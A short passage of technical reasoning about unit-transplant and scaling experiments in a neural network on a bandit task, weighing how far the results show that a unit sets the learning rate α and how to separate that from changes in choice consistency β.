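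The transplant supports only part of the strongest claim, since it moves α by 0.13, or 65% of the 0.20 needed to match the donor. Scaling the candidate and its partners together lowers α to 0.10, the value expected if the four gates jointly set it. It is therefore reasonable to conclude for now that this unit carries part of the learning rate, together with other units, provided that copying larger parts of the layer doesn't undo the effect. The results on the new bandit task support the claim that the unit shifts α, but the experimenter would have to repeat the transplant on that task to test what the unit carries.

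If the perturbed network also earns less reward, the experimenter can't yet attribute the loss to slower learning, because less consistent choices could reduce rewards too. To separate the two effects, the experimenter can multiply the log-odds by 5/3.6, or about 1.39, before each choice, which restores β from 3.6 to 5 and leaves α at 0.14. The difference in reward between this corrected network and the intact one then measures how much the lower learning rate reduces reward, as long as the behavioural model still fits.
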